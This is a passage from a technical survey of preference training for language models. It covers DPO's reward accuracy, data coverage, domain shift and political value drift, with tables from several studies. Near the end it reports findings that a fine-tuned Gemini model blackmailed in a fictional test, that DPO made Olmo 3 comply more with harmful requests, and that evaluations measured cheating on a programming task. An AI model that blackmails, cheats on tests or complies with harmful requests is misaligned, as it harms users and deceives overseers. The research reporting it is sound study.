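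Chen and colleagues also tracked three models through DPO training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the models ranked wrongly at the start. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain this failure, since the models were trained on these pairs.

A model with low ranking accuracy may still have learned something, because it might never write either response in a pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In one run with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

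Researchers still use the measure to track training. *AMaPO* (2025) treats it as predicting performance while the model stays fairly close to the reference model. The essay example shows that ranking accuracy and reward accuracy can differ whenever the loss includes a reference model, although *AMaPO* treats them as equivalent for most methods like DPO.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's contextual preference accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. Contextual preference accuracy is reward accuracy averaged over the whole population of pairs from which the training data came, and excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds its theoretical minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore means a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points,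 and one of 0.0002 means at most 2. The bound covers new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, but not new kinds of situation.

Some preferences also don't fit any set of scores. If labelers choose a candid response over a vague one 73% of the time, and the vague one over a flattering one 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that they choose the candid response over the flattering one 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error.

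Perfect reward accuracy doesn't guarantee better writing, because the chosen response can still become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that, in theory, DPO can reach its optimum by lowering only the rejected response's probability. One remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response, and another penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its starting level.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model can rank responses to new prompts correctly without being able to write the better ones. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 puzzles, each asking for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The chosen response was a valid route and the rejected response was an invalid one. On 200 new puzzles, the trained model gave the valid route the higher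 reward 99.3% of the time, but it didn't write a single valid route for any puzzle, old or new. The reward depends on the relative change in a response's probability, so if a valid route goes from one chance in a trillion to two while the probabilities of invalid routes don't change, the model ranks the routes correctly but still almost never writes the valid one.

### Separate reward models and the reward inside a DPO model

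Multiplying the change in log-probability that DPO trains by $\beta$ gives a score for any response. Researchers call this score an implicit reward, and they call a separate reward model an explicit one. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but they don't generalize equally well.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of runs. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst.

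Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the same kind of prompts but used responses from a different model. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The difference also affected what a model wrote. A small Gemma model won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 after ordinary DPO. Lin and colleagues then gave it two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the model's own responses. Its win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

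Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to surface tokens, the particular words in a response as opposed to its meaning. An explicit reward model reads its score from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and response. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one step on a pair changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a new prompt $\bar x$ by

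$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, $\eta$ the step size, $g$ a positive factor that shrinks as the model gets the pair right, and the angle brackets a dot product. The new response's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Pretraining tends to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so the lesson can carry over to different words.

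The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Suppose the chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". If only the output layer changes, a DPO step raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no". The weights for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same and their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-word setting, accuracy on unseen words stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts.

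With longer responses, implicit rewards can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained small models on 80 prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four stock phrases of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were four stock phrases of disagreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these phrases perfectly, even on 40 new prompts. When the phrases were reworded, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. For the implicit rewards, training that makes "yes" more likely after one opening makes "certainly" less likely there, and training that makes "no" less likely after another makes "nope" more likely.

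New prompts did no harm in that experiment, though they were close relatives of the training prompts. A larger experiment with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters tested greater changes of subject, using 2,000 chat pairs or 1,000 mathematics pairs for training:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
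| Chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did clearly better when the wording changed but the subject didn't. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. Lin and colleagues got a different result when they switched the prompts from Reddit to news but kept the task as summarization.

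The last row of the table supports the coverage account. Both kinds of reward, when trained on comparisons between correct and incorrect math solutions, scored near chance on chat and code. But mathematical correctness is a different standard from the quality of a chat response, so honesty might still carry over from essays to product pages.

### What the data has to cover

Every method so far depends on responses that the training data happened to contain. Song and colleagues work out when that is enough. Their strongest condition, global coverage, is that some number $C$ satisfies

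$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every model $\pi$, every training prompt $x$ and every response $y$. As before, the ratio compares the model's probability for a response with the data's. If a response never appears in the data, a model that writes it makes the ratio infinite.

The ratio matters because training limits errors only on the training data. Suppose the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model. The trained model may write some of those responses more often, which increases the weight of their errors by at most a factor of $C$. Song and colleagues show that the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives no guarantee if $C$ is infinite.

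DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses. An example with three responses to the student's essay shows the danger. The reference model writes the candid and flattering responses half the time each, and an insult essentially never. Labelers prefer the candid response in 75% of comparisons, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
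| Candid | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| Flattering | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Insult | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Both trained models make the candid response three times as likely as the flattering one, the ratio that minimizes the DPO loss. No training pair contains the insult, so both models have the same loss. The original objective would rule out Model 2 because its KL penalty for drift from the reference model is infinite. But that penalty is an average over the trained model's own responses, which DPO never samples.

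Song and colleagues use a less extreme version in their proof, in which the implicit rewards of the two familiar responses are both nearly correct. If each reward is too low by 0.1, the responses' probabilities are about 90% of what they should be, and the other 10% can go to the insult. The loss allows this without encouraging it. To rule out this failure, the data must cover the responses of every model that training might produce.

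Online training samples from the current model, so it would notice the insults. Even if the reference model wrote the insult once in a million responses, Model 2 would pay a penalty of about 13.8 points of reward each time it produced one. The penalty also limits how far the final model can move. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, changing the model can gain at most $2R$ in average reward. The best model can't do worse on the objective than the reference model, which pays no penalty, so

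$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\le 2R, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Online training therefore needs a bounded coverage ratio only for models within this distance of the starting model. The argument requires bounded rewards, because a reward model that gave the insult an unlimited score could still push the model toward it. Song and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because developers usually clip or rescale rewards. The bound for nearby models can still be very large.

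The same paper also tested a hybrid that keeps DPO's fixed pairs but adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, computed on the model's own unlabeled samples. On Reddit post summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's win rate was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and it drifted less. It still did worse than full online training, so the penalty explains only part of the online advantage.

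The insult example treats each response as unrelated to the others. A real network shares parameters across responses, so training can also raise the probability of a good response that is absent from the data. Suppose three responses have honesty scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the reference model writes each a third of the time, and the pairs contain only the first two. Labelers prefer the second to the first 75% of the time. If the model can change only the weight it puts on honesty, DPO with $\beta=1$ gives the three responses probabilities of 8%, 23% and 69%. The second response falls from a third to 23%, but only because the more honest third response gains probability.

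Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses that shared 16 features. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses, and the best response wasn't one of them. DPO and online training both raised the best response's probability, while the probabilities of preferred responses in the data fell. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, even though the data contained no information about which of them were good.

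All of this concerns response coverage, so claims about prompt coverage require separate evidence. A dataset with every possible response to every essay prompt would satisfy the condition even if it contained no product pages, coding tasks or medical questions.

### Preference training in a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, changed the domain of the prompts between training and testing. They ran three tests:

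- Summarization, from Reddit posts to news articles.
- Helpful answers, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum.
- Safety, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with SFT and five preference methods. These included DPO and GRPO, along with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. For summaries and answers, GPT-5-nano judged each model's text against a human-written one. The results for Llama, trained only on Reddit posts, show how much performance can fall:

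| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Most of DPO's gain from the comparisons carried over from Reddit posts, the training domain, to news articles. It beat SFT by 30 points on the Reddit posts and by 22 on the news articles. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain and that GRPO is less prone to this. But DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news articles, and DPO's score fell further mainly because it was so much higher than GRPO's on Reddit posts.

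A small drop can also mean that the model learned little. For example, OLMo, trained with the same DPO recipe, scored about 41% on Reddit posts and 40% on news articles.

Answers on the cooking forum scored about as well as those on the engineering forum, partly because the judge did not account for a mismatch in style. Models trained on engineering answers tended to treat cooking as an engineering problem. When Karouzos and colleagues instructed the judge to consider what suits a cooking forum, the win rate of Llama after SFT and DPO on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

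In the safety test, they conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to requests about violence. Their Llama results are weak evidence for this, because most of the training didn't teach the model to refuse cybercrime requests either. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, an automatic filter rated only 43.9% of Llama's responses to cybercrime requests as safe, and 39.5% of its responses to violent requests. Training that did work on cybercrime requests also transferred to violent ones. KTO without prior SFT raised OLMo's score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence.

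The largest gains came from prompts in the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write responses to news articles, and marked those as chosen and the original human-written summaries as rejected. SFT and then DPO with these pairs raised Llama's win rate on news articles to 78.5%. When the larger model wrote responses to Reddit posts instead, the win rate on news was 62.9%, so the larger model's better writing explains only a small part of the gain. Using a tenth of the news pairs still gave 77.1%. These results fit the coverage account, because relevant prompts mattered more than the number of examples. However, the trained model's responses became less varied, often opening with the same phrase whatever the article was about.

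Each test had only one direction of transfer, and two of the three measured skill and style more than values.

### Why fitted rewards fail on new text

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. A preference dataset records what labelers chose among the responses they saw. Training requires knowing what they would have chosen if a response had been different, for example shorter but equally honest. Researchers can infer this from observed choices only under certain conditions.

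For learned rankings to hold on new prompts, one condition is that the features that affect people's choices appear in every combination. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this latent positivity, where "latent" means that nobody has labeled the features. The lone essay pair fails this condition because the more honest response was also the longer one. The combinations must also include features of the prompt. People may want short summaries but longer stories, so a model that learned to prefer brevity from summaries could write stories that are too short.

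They tested this on UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. Then they tested reward models on new examples with the same correlation and on examples where it was negative:

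| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Scores on the ordinary test barely changed, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the damage. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63. Accuracy also fell by almost five points when the training data had no correlation, so correlation doesn't explain the whole drop.

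The other main condition is that the people who judge one kind of prompt don't differ systematically from those who judge other kinds. This often fails when people write their own prompts. A doctor may ask specialist questions and prefer technical answers, so a model could learn that everyone who asks about medicine wants technical language. The doctor's expertise is a confounder, a factor that affects both the prompts and the choices.

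Anthropic's early dataset has a similar problem, because workers judged helpfulness and harmfulness on different kinds of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which response to a provocative prompt was more helpful. They trained reward models that received the labeler's objective as an input. When each objective appeared with only one type of prompt in training, all three model designs had high accuracy on new examples of the familiar combinations but below 55% on the missing ones.

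Accuracy on the missing combinations improved as more training examples broke the match. A design with separate outputs for the two objectives did better than a simple one, and discouraging the network from encoding the objective in its shared representation helped further. None of the designs could make up for the complete absence of mixed examples.

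## What happens when both responses express the same values

Preference data can lack the difference that developers want to teach. Suppose two responses to a question about immigration take the same side, but one is better organized. Their feature difference on that political value is zero, so the calculation for this pair alone implies that training should not change that value in the model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Value Drifts*, first on standard datasets and then on pairs they built so that the two responses would disagree.

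### Measuring values as stances

Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, climate action and the death penalty. One of them is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging over a topic's answers gives three shares that sum to one. The drift for a stance is the change in its share over a stage of training:

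$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $s$ is the stance, and $v(T)_s$ is that stance's share. A drift of 0.38 means a rise of 38 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

The measure covers only opinions that a model states in chat. It can't show whether a model that supports climate action would also act on that opinion when using tools.

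### What each training stage changed

The team started from Llama 3 base models from 2024 and Qwen3 base models from 2025, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SFT changed their stances early. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 0.15.

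The two datasets lean the same way as the models. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those neutral examples were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

Preference training came next, on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, with about 61,000 pairs from each. The team compared PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They conclude that preference training on such data changes values little or not at all. These are the drifts they report for UltraFeedback:

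| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | Support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Little" describes the change on abortion better than the change on climate action, where SimPO raised support by more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The neutral share also fell in all nine cases, which would rarely happen by chance.

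To explain the small drifts, Bhatia and colleagues estimated the value gap, or how far the chosen and rejected responses differ in the values they express. They classified the stance of each response and measured the straight-line distance between the two responses' shares of each stance. The distance is 0 when both responses take the same stance and about 1.41 when one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs had a distance close to 0, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

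### Pairs that disagree

The controlled test used 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one supporting and one opposing response to each prompt. In one version of the data, the supporting response was always the chosen one, and the other version reversed the labels. The table shows the rise in the chosen stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The averages are computed from the results for each topic.

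| Method | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | Average of 11 topics, support chosen | Average of 11 topics, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

With DPO, reversing the labels on the same prompts and responses reversed the direction of the drift. The contrast must therefore have determined which stance the model adopted.

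The size of the effect is harder to explain, because the new data had a wider value gap than the old and every prompt now concerned one of the tested topics. Most prompts in the original datasets, which total about 122,000 pairs, concern something else. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses would separate the two changes, but Bhatia and colleagues don't report such a run. Without it, the greater coverage of the tested topics could explain part of the effect.

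### Why the three methods moved the model by different amounts

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favors and moves the model only partway toward a stance it doesn't favor. They reason that the DPO gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability. The formula doesn't support that reasoning. At the start of training the margin $m$ is zero for every pair, so the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half however likely the chosen response is under the reference model.

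A stance's share before training also matters, because DPO shifts log-probabilities and the same shift has a smaller effect on a stance that starts out rare. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 20, one with a 30% share rises to about 90%, while one with a 3% share rises only to about 38%.

This would explain the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where DPO raised support by an average of 0.44 and opposition by 0.23. The Llama model shows no such pattern. Its opposing share rose by more than its supporting share on six of the 11 topics, and on immigration both gains came mostly from a drop in neutral responses.

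Bhatia and colleagues also reverse the standard account of $\beta$ in DPO. They write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference in DPO, but that a larger $\beta$ does so in PPO. Both methods start from the same objective. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) also uses the solution to this objective, in which drift from the reference depends on the reward divided by $\beta$. If one response earns 1 point more than another, $\beta=1$ multiplies its odds by about 2.7, and $\beta=0.1$ multiplies them by about 22,000. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows far more drift. Bhatia and colleagues report that runs with different values of $\beta$ support their version. Short runs could produce that pattern, because $\beta$ also multiplies the DPO gradient, so a larger value can mean bigger steps early on.

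For SimPO, they point to the target margin $\gamma$ in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\gamma), \qquad m=\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. They argue that training nearly stops once $m$ reaches $\gamma$. But the gradient is scaled by $\sigma(\gamma-m)$, which is still one half at that point. With their setting of $\gamma=0.5$, it falls to a tenth only when $m$ reaches about 2.7. They also found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference, which suggests that the margin isn't the main cause.

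They attribute PPO's result to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and lowering that penalty did produce larger drifts. But DPO optimizes an objective with the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why the two methods differ so much.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain more. Following common recipes, the team gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore compares three recipes, and the differences in their results may not come from the objectives.

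Like GRPO, PPO needs the model's own responses to differ, and a model trained on WildChat mostly stays neutral. If this lack of variation is what limits PPO, it should do better on a model that takes sides more often. The results for models trained on Alpaca fit this explanation. When opposition was the chosen stance, PPO raised it by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. But the appendix lists identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error, so this result may rest on only one model.

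### Why Olmo 3 changed more

A 2026 study of a newer model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, found that the model's ranking of values changed a lot in the last SFT stage and again in DPO, but much less in reinforcement learning. The study used 43,960 queries, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each response favored either value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these judgments into a score for each value. SFT raised cautious values such as sensitivity to trauma. DPO lowered them again and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom, so the model became less safe.

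The 265 values are far from independent. Refusing is usually the best way to express some of them, such as respect for intellectual property. In many leading models, a value's rank depended heavily on how often expressing it meant refusing. Such values ranked high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

The researchers then rebuilt the test so that refusals were rare. Value changes still tended to follow a common direction from safe to unsafe, though less strongly. The models' internal representations of the values had a similar direction and a second one from emotion to logic. A model that becomes a little more willing to comply can therefore appear to change on many values at once.

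Bhalla and colleagues looked for the cause in Olmo 3's preference data. They compared the chosen and rejected responses using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Some groups of pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Olmo-3-7B, on the data. After DPO, all four refused fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

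The responses in the same data differed little in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, except in answers about physics. DPO changed general sycophancy only slightly, while the same training run shifted a disposition on which the responses did differ. The value-gap explanation predicts this result. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models were already quite sycophantic after SFT and had less room to get worse.

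The developers of Olmo 3 had deliberately widened the gap between responses, but in quality. They describe in *Olmo 3* (2025) how they first updated an older recipe by using stronger models to write the responses and a stronger GPT model to judge them. The new pairs did no better than the old ones, probably because nearly all the responses were good. The developers then made sure that weaker models contributed responses and took the worst response as the rejected one. They combined these pairs with others that always favored a large Qwen model's response over a much smaller one's:

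| Preference data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated recipe | 55.4 |
| Updated recipe, weak models added, worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Larger Qwen model over smaller one | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

These benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat. The developers didn't measure whether the paired responses differed in values, but always favoring the larger model's response can introduce such differences by accident. About a tenth of the roughly 260,000 prompts came from safety datasets. If the small model refuses a harmful request and the large one complies, training on that pair teaches the model to comply. Bhalla and colleagues report that some of the rejected responses are refusals of harmful requests.

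A wider gap could therefore plausibly explain why DPO moved Olmo 3's values on refusal. Whether it explains the whole difference from *Value Drifts* is unknown, because no one has measured the stance gap in Olmo 3's pairs. The two tests also measure different things. A modest shift in willingness to comply can greatly change a ranking of 265 values, but in a test of political stances it shows up mainly as fewer neutral answers. The neutral share fell in every UltraFeedback result in the earlier table. Since many of WildChat's neutral examples are refusals, that fall may be a smaller version of what happened to Olmo 3.

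The Olmo developers' own safety scores are mixed. From SFT to DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9. If the score also penalizes needless refusals, refusing less often overall could raise one part of it while lowering another.

### When the contrast points the right way and the model doesn't follow

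The study of Olmo 3's values also found that training the SFT version of Olmo with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs made it less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers suggest this happened because the chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

This looks like a failure of response coverage, because the pairs don't include the refusal the model would have given. A developer who checked only the direction of the contrast would have expected a safer model.

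The starting point also affected how far the model moved. Reversing the labels on a smaller set of Olmo 3's own pairs shifted the model's values toward safety more than the original labels had shifted them away from it, even though the gap between the responses was the same in both runs.

A dataset can also contain many pairs with a wide value gap and still produce little overall change, because the contrasts can cancel each other out. When the researchers trained a model on only the half of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs that pushed toward less safe values, it became less safe than when trained on all the pairs.

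### When later training seems to change nothing

The largest models with a comparable result are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, compared versions that received only Gemini's SFT after pretraining with the released models, which had also gone through the later training stages. The two versions of each model scored similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had expected a bigger difference, and they don't extend the finding to other model families.

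This comparison is weaker evidence about contrasts than it appears. It combines all the later training stages, so it can't isolate the effect of preference pairs. It also doesn't show whether the later data contained responses that differed in these values, or whether such differences canceled out. A null result would count against the contrast account only if it came from pairs with a wide and consistent value gap, on relevant prompts, with enough training to change the model. The closest case in *Value Drifts* is PPO on the models trained on WildChat, but those models rarely wrote the responses that PPO needed to compare.

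SFT can also pass on values that another model learned from contrasts. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's SFT prompts with responses from different models. When trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, the model blackmailed in a fictional test and often doubted that the year was really 2026, as Gemini models tend to do. With Olmo's original responses instead, both habits largely disappeared.

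Prompt coverage was identical in the two runs, so the responses must have made the difference, even though SFT included no rejected alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have acquired such habits at any earlier stage, including reinforcement learning, where it would have learned them by comparing responses. So even if a model's values can be traced to SFT, they may have first come from a contrast.

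## How many different prompts preference training needs

A developer with a fixed labeling budget can collect two responses to each of many prompts, or more responses to each of fewer prompts. The money should go to more prompts if coverage matters most, but it can go to extra responses if contrast matters most and those responses differ in the right way.

### One budget spread three ways

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice directly. This team is different from the Song and colleagues who proved the coverage theorem. They used OPT-1.3B (2022) and LLaMA-7B (2023), so the scores are outdated. Their data was Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set, which has two responses per prompt. They added two more per prompt from older models, Curie and Alpaca, and ranked all four with a reward model.

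They trained with preference ranking optimization (PRO), which teaches a model to favor the top response over all the others, then the second over those below it, and so on. PRO also includes an SFT loss on the top response. For comparison, they ran plain SFT on the top response alone. A second reward model scored what the trained models wrote:

| Prompts and responses per prompt | OPT, PRO | OPT, SFT | LLaMA, PRO | LLaMA, SFT |
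|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 with 2 | 53.78 | 52.63 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 with 3 | 54.67 | 54.18 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 with 4 | 55.30 | 55.06 | 57.50 | 56.13 |
| 3,000 with 4 | 54.19 | 53.03 | 55.35 | 56.14 |

The first three rows all use 48,000 responses, and in every column the score rises as the number of prompts falls. The last row uses 12,000 responses but still scores higher than the first. But more prompts helped when the number of responses per prompt stayed the same. With two responses per prompt, going from 3,000 to 24,000 prompts raised OPT's score under PRO from 50.13 to 53.78.

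Song and colleagues conclude that a few prompts are enough to activate a model's potential for alignment, and that extra responses give it a clearer signal through comparison. The SFT results cast doubt on the second claim. SFT trains only on the top-ranked response, so extra responses can help only by including a better one. Adding two responses to each of the same 12,000 prompts raised OPT's score by 2.5 points under PRO and 2.8 under SFT, and LLaMA's by about 3 points under both. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from picking the best of four responses instead of the best of two.

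The scoring may also have favored extra responses. The reward model that picked the top response and the one that scored the results both came from OpenAssistant and probably scored responses similarly. GPT-4 also rated LLaMA's outputs higher after training with more responses per prompt, so the ranking doesn't depend on those reward models alone. A bigger limitation is that the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. If 3,000 prompts already represent most of what a dataset contains, another 21,000 would add little on a test drawn from it. On a test of unfamiliar situations, more prompts could have helped more than extra responses.

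### Variety as opposed to number

The same team tried to measure prompt diversity by counting 2-grams, pairs of neighboring tokens. For a dataset with $m$ prompts, they define it as

$$d = \frac{\text{distinct 2-grams}}{\text{all 2-grams}} \times m^{0.5}$$

The fraction falls when prompts repeat each other's wording, and the exponent, which the researchers chose by hand, makes each extra prompt count for less. Across datasets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, the trained models' scores rose almost linearly with $d$. A straight line fit the scores better when they were plotted against $d$ than against the number of prompts.

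It is easy to beat a plain count in that comparison, because scores rose quickly and then leveled off, and any measure that also levels off would fit them better. Larger datasets were also more diverse by this measure, so we can't tell from the fit whether diversity or size raised the scores.

Another of their experiments held the number of prompts fixed. They started from 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 more, chosen either at random or for having few 2-grams in common with existing prompts. The second method raised $d$ from 18.86 to 19.75. Over six comparisons, scores changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, averaging a gain of about 0.25. This is weak evidence that variety helps, but the method was also a weak way to add variety. Different wording doesn't guarantee a different kind of situation. Two requests for feedback on an essay may share few words, while a question about a lie and a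 request for the same lie as a line in a play may share most of their words.

### When developers reuse prompts

Developers of later models got a different result from adding responses to existing prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO improved with more unique prompts, but not significantly with new response pairs for the same 64,000 prompts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling family of models, reports that sampling extra responses to existing prompts at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is) gave slightly worse results. The developers recommend using diverse, unique prompts instead.

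These findings are compatible with those of Song and colleagues if the value of an extra response depends on whether it adds something new. Curie and Alpaca differed from the models that wrote the original pairs, so they could supply a better top response. Resampling a model at another temperature mostly produces responses similar to those it already gives. The Tülu team did get better results when they kept the prompts from existing datasets but regenerated the responses and labels with a stronger process.

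New prompts aren't always better either. In the Tülu experiments, adding real user prompts that the model had already seen during SFT worked better than adding a mixture of seen and unseen ones. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO results don't rise steadily with more data, and it treats dataset size as a setting to tune. It also reports that increasing the share of coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. Adding prompts from a domain can therefore fail to help even in that domain, perhaps because the responses paired for those prompts contrast poorly.

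All these scores are averages over benchmarks of skills and chat quality. None of the teams checked whether a value appeared in more kinds of situation.

### What a mathematical bound implies

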